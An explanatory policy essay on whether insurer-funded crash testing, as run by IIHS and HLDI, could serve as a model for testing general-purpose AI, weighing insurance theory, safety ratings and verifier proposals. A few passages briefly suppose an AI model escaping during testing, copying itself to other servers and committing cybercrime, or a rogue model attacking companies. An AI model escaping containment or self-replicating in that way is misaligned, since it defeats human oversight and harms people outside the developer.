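# Can the insurer crash-testing model transfer to general-purpose AI?

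## How does insurer-funded crash testing work, and why did it succeed?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, funded by car insurers, that crashes new cars into barriers and publishes a safety rating for each model. Carmakers have redesigned their cars to earn better ratings, and drivers of the better-rated models die less often in crashes. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Frazier (2023) proposed a testing body for artificial intelligence that would copy the Institute's laboratories, expert staff and independence.

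In the insurer crash-testing model, insurers jointly fund an independent body that tests products and publishes ratings, which presses makers to improve their products. Whether this could work for general-purpose AI depends on why it worked for cars. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task and have no single intended use, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

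### How insurance works

An insurer collects a payment, called a premium, from each of many customers and promises in return to pay for certain losses. A customer who suffers such a loss makes a claim. Most customers make no claim in a given year, so everyone's premiums cover the claims of a few, which insurers call pooling. As long as one crash does not cause others, an insurer with a million drivers can predict fairly closely how many will crash next year and set prices accordingly, even though nobody can predict whether a particular driver will. Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, on what conditions and at what price. Most policies have a policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay.

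Drivers have a little less reason to avoid damage when they know an insurer will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is generally hopeful that insurers can improve safety, which makes this concession somewhat more credible. So if American car insurers have made roads safer, they did it through work other than paying claims.

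### The Institute and its database

Academics studied crash safety before insurers did. According to Frazier, reports from the Automobile Crash Injury Research project led carmakers to fit safer door latches without being legally required to. In 1959, three insurance associations representing 80 percent of the American car insurance market founded IIHS to fund other people's safety work. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became a research organisation itself ten years later under William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. The field had concentrated on preventing crashes, but Haddon wanted researchers to look for anything that reduced the harm, including changes to the car that helped people survive a crash.

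For the next two decades, the Institute influenced carmakers mainly through federal regulation. Its bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, and its tests of fuel tanks that ruptured in rear crashes led to new federal rules. It opened its own crash laboratory in rural Virginia in 1992 and began publishing crash-test ratings in 1995.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister body founded in 1972, collects insurance claims rather than running crash tests. The claims come from insurers that hold about 85 percent of the market, and HLDI publishes the losses for each make and model. They fall under six kinds of cover, including collision (damage to the customer's own car), property damage liability (damage to somebody else's) and bodily injury liability. One of HLDI's earliest findings suggested that larger cars had lower collision losses, the opposite of what most people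 presumed.

### One test from start to finish

By the early 2010s nearly every new car earned a good rating in the Institute's oldest crash test, the moderate overlap front test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with 40 percent of its width. Drivers of those cars still died in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured these drivers, only the front corner of the car had struck the other vehicle, tree or pole. Such a blow often misses the frame rail, a main beam of the car's structure, so the passenger compartment has to absorb much of the energy.

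Engineers turned that pattern into a test. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, with only 25 percent of its width striking the barrier and a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat. The grade (good, acceptable, marginal or poor) depends on how far the structure pushes into the occupant compartment, what the instruments in the dummy record, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement. IIHS buys its test cars from dealers because it does not want carmakers choosing them, its president, David Harkey, said in *Crash and Learn* (2021), a webinar run by the Travelers Institute, the policy arm of the insurer Travelers. IIHS crashes around 100 cars a year. Some ratings come from a carmaker's own test data, which IIHS checks, or carry over from a model with the same structure.

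When IIHS ran the new test in 2012, about 10 percent of the cars earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. IIHS released the results to the press, as it had since the 1990s, when a television report showed a Mitsubishi Galant in the government's full-width crash test and then the same model crumpling in the IIHS offset test. Carmakers reinforced footwells and safety cages and reworked belts and airbags. Some strengthened only the driver's side, the side IIHS tested, so IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. By 2023, nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both tests.

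IIHS has also toughened or retired other tests once most cars did well on them. When it introduced its side test in 2003, it used a striking barrier the size of an SUV or pickup of the time, because the government's barrier was the size of a car (IIHS, 2025). Once nearly all cars did well but people were still dying in more severe side crashes, it introduced a version with a heavier, faster barrier and 82 percent more crash energy. It retired its roof-strength test in 2022, when cars' results differed little. The requirements for its Top Safety Pick award, which combines the separate tests, also change from year to year. In March 2026, IIHS made a tougher test of crash-avoidance systems a condition of the award, and more than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested by then already met the standard (IIHS, 2026).

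Insurance claims start this cycle less often than one might expect. To study deaths, which are rare, the researchers rely mostly on the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a federal census of fatal crashes. Claims are more useful where losses are frequent and fairly cheap. IIHS began to rate head restraints because neck sprains are the injury that Americans report most often to car insurers, and HLDI's analyses of claims prompted IIHS to test automatic braking. The model therefore depends partly on public records that insurers neither own nor pay for.

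### Who pays, and why rivals join

More than 100 insurers fund the two institutes, and together they write 94 percent of the premiums for private car liability cover in the United States. IIHS's *Member groups* lists State Farm, GEICO, Progressive and Allstate, which compete hard for the same drivers. Under the terms in IIHS's *Membership*, each member pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its car liability premiums, so every company that joins lowers the bill for the rest. Newcomers pay 20 percent of their full share in the first year and reach the full amount in the fifth. Members contributed about $600 million between 1999 and 2024, or some $23 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size.

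It is puzzling that insurers pay for crash tests at all. Trout, drawing on the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, explains that when an insurer spends money on making its customers safer, a competitor may offer those customers a lower price and collect the benefit. Safer car models are an extreme case, since every company that insures the model gains, whether or not it paid for the test. This problem is mostly solved because nearly all insurers are members and pay dues in proportion to their market share. A company with a tenth of the market pays roughly a tenth of the cost and gets roughly a tenth of the savings, and little of the benefit goes to non-members.

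That explains why the members as a group come out ahead, but not quite why each one stays. A single company could leave, save its dues and still benefit from safer cars. But it would lose access to HLDI's pooled claims, which only members can use. Drew Woods, who ran the data science team for personal insurance at Travelers, told the 2021 webinar that his company had about 3 percent of the country's insured private vehicles, while HLDI had data on about 80 percent. Even in Connecticut, part of the company's home region, HLDI had ten times as much data as Travelers, and in Washington State it had forty times as much. Travelers insured a few thousand electric cars, while HLDI had records on roughly 1.5 million. An insurer that quit would have to price new kinds of car with far less data. The database probably does more to keep members from leaving than the crash tests do.

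Trout reviews why insurers try to reduce losses even though they could lose business in the long run if crashes became rare. Once a policy is in force, the insurer saves money on every claim that does not happen, and cheaper cover attracts customers. Customers may stop buying insurance once the danger has shrunk, but this is less of a worry where the law requires insurance, as it does for drivers in nearly every American state.

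It also helped that insurers targeted carmakers rather than drivers. Trout notes that insurers do little to make individual consumers more careful about small risks, because consumers are numerous and varied and cannot supply the information an insurer would need. Manufacturers are few and know their products well. American insurers cover more than 200 million private vehicles, but 20 carmakers sell almost all of the new ones, so pressing carmakers to improve safety is far cheaper than coaching drivers one at a time.

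Insurer funding also makes the ratings easier to believe. A laboratory that depended on carmakers' fees would have a reason to be lenient, but insurers have little reason to want inflated ratings because they pay the claims when cars turn out worse than rated. Frazier attributes much of the Institute's standing to this financial independence and to its long record of public disputes with carmakers and regulators.

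### Ratings or premiums?

A safer car could earn its maker money in two ways. Buyers might choose it because it rated well, or because insurers charged less to cover it. Any attempt to copy the model would therefore need either buyers who care about published ratings or insurers with enough at stake to offer discounts.

There is good evidence that safety ratings affect which cars people buy. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) studied new-vehicle registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Cars that win the IIHS safety award may sell more because they are better cars, so Duong and Scott used changes in the award's requirements to isolate its effect. For example, one of the eight tests had no minimum grade in 2017 but required at least an "acceptable" in 2018, so two cars with identical test results could differ in whether they won. Holding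 test results constant, they found that an award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, which would increase the average model's market share from 0.6 percent to 0.66 percent. Part of this effect comes from carmakers and dealers advertising the award.

Dealer surveys also suggest that crash ratings affect sales, but they are weaker evidence. In *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, the dealers who supplied figures reported that sales of the Volvo S60, a top performer, were 41 percent higher after the first small overlap results in 2012 than in the week before. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers reported that sales rose 14 percent for the Subaru Forester and fell 2 percent for the Jeep Patriot. These comparisons cover short periods and rely on figures that dealers chose to report, so they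 cannot separate the effect of the ratings from other influences on sales at the time.

Insurers can influence car choice through premiums. Woods described using HLDI's loss data to set prices for individual models, and insurers give discounts for features such as airbags and anti-theft devices. It is much less clear how large the discounts for a good crash rating are, or whether they have led any buyer to choose a different car. The Institute doesn't mention these discounts when it explains its own influence. It says manufacturers design with the tests in mind because they know buyers consult the ratings. In its strategic plan for 2025–29, IIHS-HLDI treats public awareness of its brand as key to the ratings' effect and lists influencers and car-buying websites as ways to raise it. This suggests that premiums are not the main way it influences carmakers.

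We should also expect premiums to influence carmakers less than ratings do, because an insurer's payout for a death stops at the policy limit. For most drivers, that limit is a small fraction of the $13.7 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death in 2024. So even a premium that tracked the insurer's costs perfectly would understate what a stronger door pillar is worth to the person behind it. Published ratings have no such limit, because buyers decide for themselves how much they value their own lives. On this evidence, most of the pressure on carmakers came from the ratings, which insurers funded. Premiums seem to have added a modest effect that nobody has measured well.

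A weakness of relying on buyers is that they pay mainly for their own protection. Heavier vehicles protect their occupants but endanger everyone else. Earlier studies cited by Duong and Scott found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47 percent. IIHS's frontal tests simulate a collision between vehicles of equal weight, so the ratings don't account for weight. Duong and Scott argue that this omission is beneficial. They estimate that if the ratings did account for weight, buyers would choose vehicles 7 pounds heavier for every 100-pound rise in average vehicle weight, and the immediate cost in deaths could reach $215 million.

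Pedestrians do not choose the car that hits them. Their deaths in the United States rose by 80 percent between 2009 and 2021, while occupant ratings were improving. IIHS responded in 2019 by testing braking systems that detect pedestrians, and it made a high score a requirement for its award. Buyers who want an award-winning car for their own sake now also pay for some of the pedestrian's safety. This works as long as buyers value the award.

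### How much safer the cars became

Every few years, IIHS researchers check crash records to see whether good laboratory ratings correspond to fewer deaths on the road. The table shows their comparisons of good and poor ratings, as IIHS summarised them in 2025, and a newer estimate of lives saved from *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026).

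| Test | First year | Good rating compared with poor | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 46% lower risk of driver death in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 70% lower risk of driver death in a left-side crash | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 34% lower risk of death or serious injury in a rollover | 1,432 |
| Small overlap front, driver side | 2012 | 12% lower risk of driver death in any frontal crash | 3,592 |
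| Small overlap front, passenger side | 2017 | No published comparison | 185 |

The side-crash result is the most convincing. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, studied only vehicles with standard side airbags, so the 70 percent lower risk of death in vehicles rated good is not just the effect of having an airbag. They also adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight. The risk fell with each step up the rating scale. Compared with a poor rating, it was 49 percent lower for marginal and 64 percent lower for acceptable.

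The frontal results are less precise. It is fairly safe to say that better ratings go with a lower risk of death, but not by how much. Federal databases do not record small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, had to measure the effect across all frontal crashes, which probably dilutes it. The 5 percent advantage they found for marginal over poor was not statistically significant. For the moderate overlap test, the Institute usually quotes the 46 percent figure, but Schumacher and colleagues, citing a 2005 study by Charles Farmer, give 74 percent lower odds of death in head-on crashes and 34 percent across all crashes. The margin of error on the second figure includes no effect.

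To get from risks to lives, Schumacher and colleagues asked how many people would have died each year if the share of good-rated cars on the road had never risen. They compared deaths per registered vehicle in cars rated good with those in all other rated cars, and called the proportional reduction the effectiveness, E. If D people died in a given year, and the share of good-rated cars had risen from G₀ at the start to G₁, then

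lives saved = D × E × (G₁ − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G₁).

The division gives the number of people who would have died if no car had been good, and the rest of the formula calculates how many of those deaths the additional good cars prevented. For example, if 1,000 people died in side crashes, E was 0.47 and the share of good cars had risen from 20 to 90 percent, the estimate would be about 570 lives saved. The total across tests and years, with separate calculations for people who wore seat belts and people who did not, is 48,352 lives.

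IIHS (2026) compared the value of those lives, $538 billion, with the $600 million from insurers and announced a nearly 900-fold return. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out what carmakers, and ultimately their customers, paid for stronger structures and more airbags. The total of 48,352 also credits the ratings with every gain in the share of good cars after the first year, which assumes that carmakers would otherwise have made no progress for a quarter of a century. All three researchers work for IIHS. They did, however, lower the total by leaving out cars that IIHS never rated, some of which must have improved too.

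There is little outside confirmation. Duong and Scott also estimated that an award lowers the risk of death in a two-car collision by 0.18 percentage points, but the average risk in their sample was only 0.11 percent. Since a risk cannot fall below zero, the estimate supports the direction of the effect but little else.

### Automatic braking and the question of credit

The spread of automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself to avoid or soften a collision, is the Institute's best-known recent success, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit. HLDI found from insurance claims that an early Volvo system was preventing crashes. IIHS began rating such systems in 2013, when they were rare and optional. It then worked with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to get carmakers to join a voluntary pledge. Ten signed at first, and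 by 2016, 20 had promised to fit the system to virtually all their cars by September 2022. It is now standard on nearly every new passenger vehicle, and IIHS finds that it halves police-reported rear-end crashes.

Regulators and insurers both helped spread automatic braking, but carmakers had invented it before anyone rated it. The early tests were also limited. In a comment to NHTSA, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Issues Public Comment to DOT* (2023), David Kidd and David Aylor of IIHS acknowledged that the original test conditions, in both IIHS's programme and the government's, matched only a small proportion of real rear-end crashes. The replacement test uses higher speeds and covers nearly a third. Ratings also change only new cars, and Woods estimated in 2021 that it would take almost another 20 years for 90 percent of the cars on American roads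 to have automatic braking.

Throughout this history, the effect of the Institute's ratings is similarly hard to separate from that of government action. Federal safety standards date from 1968 and the government's own crash ratings from the late 1970s, well before the Institute's. NHTSA researchers estimated in 2024 that half a century of vehicle safety technology saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone, about half of them through seat belts. Apart from the first few years of the government's ratings, they credited neither rating programme with saving lives, because the improvements overlapped with technologies they had already counted.

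Schumacher and colleagues use the timing of the tests to argue that the IIHS ratings had a large effect. The government's side test began with the 1997 model year, six years before the IIHS one. By the time the government added a side test against a pole, for 2012, about 90 percent of the cars that IIHS rated were already earning a good rating on its side test. To avoid crediting the ratings with the benefits of federal rules, the researchers also counted only vehicles with airbags and, for later model years, electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. These are reasonable arguments for a large effect, but they cannot show what carmakers would have done without the ratings.

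Roads and drivers changed as well. States passed seat-belt laws and introduced licences that give teenagers full driving rights in stages, and towns built roundabouts. IIHS research encouraged some of this, and insurers also fought as far as the Supreme Court to get airbags into cars. The Institute tells prospective members that it does not lobby, but according to its own history it lobbied for decades for an airbag requirement. Insurers improved car safety through both ratings and government, and some of the gains from their tests became permanent only when a federal rule took over.

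### Six conditions

The history suggests six conditions that made the model work for cars.

1. Insurers bear the losses. Someone's insurer pays for most crashes, so safer cars save the industry money. The share need not be complete: insurers pay far less than the full cost of a death, and that was still enough to make a small annual budget worthwhile.

2. Losses are many and mostly independent. Crashes happen every day, to different people and for different reasons. Insurers can learn from them steadily, and no single event brings in claims from all their customers at once.

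3. Insurers pool claims data by model. No company alone sees enough crashes of one model to judge it early, and access to the pool gives each company a reason to keep paying.

4. The product stays the same long enough for a rating to mean something. IIHS tested a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer, and the poor rating applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004.

5. The test is repeatable and predicts injury. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, 10 centimetres less intrusion by the pillar beside the driver went with a 30 percent lower risk of death on the road. Without a link of that kind, makers could improve their scores and leave the danger where it was.

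6. Buyers or makers respond to ratings. Car buyers could understand a four-step grade, cared about it because their own bodies were at stake, and had rival models to choose from.

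## What is the case for insurers shaping AI safety?

Fire, boiler and nuclear insurers have all tried to prevent the losses they cover, a practice legal scholars call regulation by insurance. In theory, the conditions, prices and standards insurers set reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. People who want insurers to make AI safer rely mostly on this theory. They often cite IIHS as proof that it works, but most want insurers to do far more than publish ratings.

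### What insurers can do about risk

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers have to know how likely a loss is before they can set a price, and they can use the same knowledge to identify which precautions would prevent the loss. A government inspector usually knows less and doesn't lose money when a rule turns out badly.

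The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, describes the tools insurers use to reduce risk. The most basic is price. A regulator must decide whether every building needs sprinklers, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for them and let each owner decide whether they are worth the cost. Insurers also give advice. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill was built, and product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings. After a loss, an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application, which gives applicants a reason to tell the truth. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff (2012) sorted such tools into seven categories.

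Insurers can also pay for precautions that no single customer would buy. LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so the buyer pays the whole price but gets only part of the benefit. An insurer with many customers in the same city gets more of that benefit, and insurers often discount premiums by 20 percent for cars with the device. Much AI safety research has the same problem, since a developer that pays for it cannot keep rivals from using the results.

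Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that supporters expect too much of these tools, which mostly offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A deductible, for example, keeps customers careful only because it leaves them uninsured for the first part of each loss. Such tools can bring customers back towards the care they would have taken without insurance, but making them more careful than that is much harder. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot, because people do not become careless in exact proportion to their cover.

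The sceptics can also point to cases where insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate, and helped customers avoid blame rather than prevent accidents. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's 2015 study of insurance against discrimination claims, in which insurers mostly coached employers on how to keep employees from suing. A liability insurer saves the same money whether its customer does less harm or just loses fewer lawsuits. Still, even the sceptics accept that insurers sometimes make people safer, particularly insurers that specialise in one industry. The two sides disagree about how often this happens and under what conditions.

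### Trout's two steps

In December 2025, Trout proposed a way to tell when insurers will help improve safety and applied it to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the research.

Suppose a company knew exactly how dangerous its product was and had to pay for all the harm it did. It would keep spending on safety until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm, which is as much care as anyone could reasonably ask. Insurance could only make such a company less careful. So insurers can improve safety only where some distortion has already made companies too careless. Trout first looks for these distortions, then asks whether insurers would prevent enough losses to outweigh the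 moral hazard their policies create.

The standard example of a distortion is a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. It has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns. If it has to insure against those losses, it pays for them in advance through its premiums, which it can lower by taking more care. Trout once thought this was the main problem with AI developers, but changed position after looking at their finances. Insurers probably could not cover more than about $20 billion of one company's losses, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. On mid-2025 figures, startups such as Mistral and Anthropic probably could not, though the leading ones have grown enormously since. Insurance does little about this problem for the largest developers, because a loss large enough to bankrupt them would also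 be more than an insurer could cover.

Trout worries more about the race between developers. A company will win business by fixing a fault its customers notice, but probably not by preparing for a catastrophe that may never happen, at least not soon enough to satisfy its investors. Trout's evidence that developers neglect such catastrophes includes press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. An insurer would not care which of its customers won the race, so it could hold all of them to the same minimum standard.

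Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have more priority. When the question mentioned everyday harms such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones, but one change of wording is weak evidence for that.

Overconfidence makes the race to build powerful AI worse. The company that builds the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and technology startup founders tend to be optimists. Insurers are more cautious, partly because regulators force them to be. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

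AI developers also share a reputation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry suffered for one operator's accident. The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself and would like AI developers to do the same before an accident.

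The nuclear example is less favourable to insurers than it first appears. The operators already had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer when the accident happened. Trout concludes that mutuals do better. But the accident frightened every operator, and a federal regulator could revoke their licences, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the insurance.

### Why catastrophes, and why outsiders?

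Trout sorts accidents by their size and by whether they harm the company's customers or outsiders. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice causes a small product accident. If a model escaped during testing, copied itself to other servers and committed major cybercrimes, that would be a catastrophe for outsiders. Trout counts a rare, sudden loss of more than $100 million as catastrophic.

Insurers can add least when faults are frequent and harm customers, because customers complain or leave and the company soon learns what went wrong. For example, AI models still sometimes make things up, but any developer that solved this would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so there is little need for insurers to push developers to try. People who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere, and companies can't learn from experience how to prevent a disaster that has never happened.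 Trout therefore expects insurers to do the most good by preventing catastrophic harm to people who aren't customers.

A market for insurance against product faults is also emerging without government help. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe small AI vendors that buy insurance to reassure large corporate customers and then have to adopt the safeguards the insurer demands. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they are describing their own business. The mechanism is plausible, but it only addresses faults that corporate buyers already worry about.

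This makes IIHS an awkward example to cite in support of the theory. Its crash ratings mostly protect car buyers from everyday accidents, where Trout expects insurers to add least. Trout treats cars as an exception because buyers could not judge a car's crash safety themselves and insurers were well placed to inform them. AI buyers have some of the same trouble, especially companies that use AI widely in their own business. But someone who accepts Trout's argument should be more interested in the nuclear mutual than in public ratings for chatbots.

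### Would insurers make the effort?

An insurer may do nothing even when companies are too careless. Insurers tend to work hardest on a few large customers, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. Specialists do better than general insurers, and an insurer without competitors can keep more of the benefit of its research. A single mutual for the handful of frontier developers would have all these advantages.

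The most useful evidence comes from pollution insurance. In the studies Trout cites, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made them less likely. This fits Trout's argument, but engineers already knew how tanks leak and how to inspect them. An insurer would first have to learn much of this about AI systems.

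Insurers' incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, which courts often judge by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry might then prefer to keep industry standards low, because higher ones would make more of its customers liable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so the insurer has more to gain from prevention and less from legal manoeuvres. Trout favours strict liability for this reason.

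A more basic obstacle is that insurers least want to cover the catastrophes where they could do the most good. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and proposes requiring a few frontier developers to buy large policies against such losses. Trout also accepts that insurers will never replace the police, which matters because many of the worst scenarios involve criminals who misuse AI on purpose. Trout doesn't estimate how large any of the benefits would be. The framework identifies where insurers might help more convincingly than it shows that they would help enough to justify making anyone buy insurance.

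### Who should employ the tester?

Some American lawmakers would rather have private companies check AI developers without involving insurers. The government would set the required level of safety and license competing companies, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers that meet it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version of it, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters say verifiers would understand AI better than legislators do and could update their standards faster.

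Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes how far these plans had got by late July 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties support, was before the US House of Representatives after its introduction that month. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.
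- Connecticut had passed a law that spring creating a pilot lasting several years. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813 had failed. It would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body that the state attorney general had accredited.
- Virginia had told a state commission to study the idea.

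Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop for the most lenient one. Banks did the same with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, choosing whichever would rate their securities well. Competition between verifiers, which supporters see as a strength, could therefore lower standards. If a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have in California, the developer has little reason to do more for safety than the certificate requires.

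Supporters of private verifiers answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that passes everyone. Weil argues that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers to do this well, and that supporters proposed private verifiers because the government lacks that expertise.

Weil would have insurers assess developers' safety instead. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that judged a dangerous developer safe would pay for the mistake. The insurer could hire the same experts as a verifier, or hire the verifier itself. It would also monitor the developer throughout the policy, since it could lose money at any point during that time. A new training run or the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer.

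Both sides cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation whose mark appears on billions of products, in support of their case. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests and people still trust them, which seems to show that a tester can be honest about its own clients. Weil points out that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when electrical faults burned buildings down. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers came to use the mark to decide whether to cover a risk, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. Weil thinks manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because a faulty lamp would usually burn the person who bought it, so buyers insist on a reliable mark. A rogue AI model could attack a company that had never dealt with its developer, and that company couldn't press the developer for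 better testing by refusing to buy.

This is a good reason not to rely on buyers alone. But UL has stayed credible even though manufacturers pay for its testing, which suggests that insurers may matter more for starting a testing body than for running one.

Weil also cites IIHS, but this comparison is weaker. Carmakers neither choose IIHS nor pay for it. Under Weil's plan, a developer would choose its insurer and pay the premium, so it could shop for leniency just as it could among verifiers. Unlike a lenient verifier, a lenient insurer eventually pays claims, but if the harm is rare, it may collect premiums for a long time first. Trout warns that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers, and that individual underwriters can sell cheap policies and leave the losses to their successors. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for harms that happen often enough to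 produce claims within a few years.

For the most extreme catastrophes, Weil accepts that insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor", because the losses would bankrupt them too. Weil proposes requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments, making them liable for false ones, and keeping some public oversight of these risks. That oversight would need government experts, and Weil criticizes the verifiers for the same requirement.

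Weil's best reply is that many precautions would prevent some catastrophes as well as ordinary losses. These include better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents. Weil points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. The same failures could cause much greater harm.

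Defenders of verifiers have other good answers. A verifier can examine a danger that no insurer will cover, and it can start before anyone has worked out how to price AI insurance. A licensing agency could recheck a sample of the verifiers' work, which would take fewer experts than assessing every model. The agency could also assign a verifier to each developer to stop developers from shopping around. Governments could also combine the two plans. Weil says Congress could pass an amendment connecting the FRONTIER Act's verifiers to insurance, so that they would work for someone who would lose money if they were wrong.

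### Proposals to copy the car institute

The consortium Frazier proposed in 2023 is the most direct copy of IIHS. It would design and update tests for AI models and publish results that ordinary people could understand. It would not license or punish anyone, so Frazier expected it to be cheaper and less controversial than a new regulator. Its main purpose was to reduce developers' information advantage over outsiders. OpenAI, for example, had released ChatGPT without giving outsiders useful details of its design, training data or computing power.

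Frazier saw that the people best able to write the tests could earn more at the companies they would be testing, and suggested paying them well until the consortium had a reputation that would attract them. Choosing the tests is also a problem. Frazier's example of a promising one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, measures how well AI models learn new skills, which is closer to testing their capability than their safety.

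In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a larger role for insurers in a report on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. They urged insurers, and the reinsurers who take on part of insurers' risk, to form or support a research body like IIHS. It would study how failures could spread through many companies and develop shared protections, such as "circuit-breakers" for an economy full of agents. As with crash tests, no single insurer has much reason to pay for this work alone.

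The proposed body would do only part of what IIHS and HLDI do. A shared database would collect incidents, separate organisations would write standards, and insurers would test their own customers' systems or require the customers to have them tested. Trout and colleagues also want a rating schedule for agents, modelled on one that insurers use for fire protection. Its main readers would presumably be underwriters, whereas the IIHS ratings influenced carmakers mostly through the public. If developers don't expect to lose sales over a poor result, more of the pressure to improve will have to come from insurers.

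As evidence that pooled claims can improve safety, the report cites the Closed Claims Project, which studied malpractice claims against American anaesthesiologists. Researchers used insurers' records to develop new safety measures, deaths fell sharply, and insurance became easier to get. The project is a useful precedent for learning from claims, but the researchers needed a supply of claims to study.

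The report has 37 authors, and many have a stake in AI insurance. Four work for AIUC, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. The other authors include Weil and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Fathom. According to the report, authors do not necessarily agree with all of it and do not speak for their employers, so it does not show that OpenAI or QBE has agreed to anything. AIUC estimates that the United States could lose $200 billion of output over a decade if insurers do not do their part. That estimate warrants particular caution. AIUC scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast by the change in one input, without access to the full model.

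### Who should pay?

Frazier offered three ways to fund the consortium. AI insurers could pay if enough of them existed, or the largest developers could set up a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The government could also fund it the way it funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money through the Federal Reserve rather than Congress's usual budget process.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which it estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. A single contribution from the middle of that range would be more than the roughly $23 million that car insurers have together paid IIHS in an average year.

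Under their plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and regularly move them between companies. This answers much of Weil's objection, since no developer could hire its own assessor. But developers as a group would still prefer easy tests, and if the payments were voluntary, developers could stop paying after a bad result.

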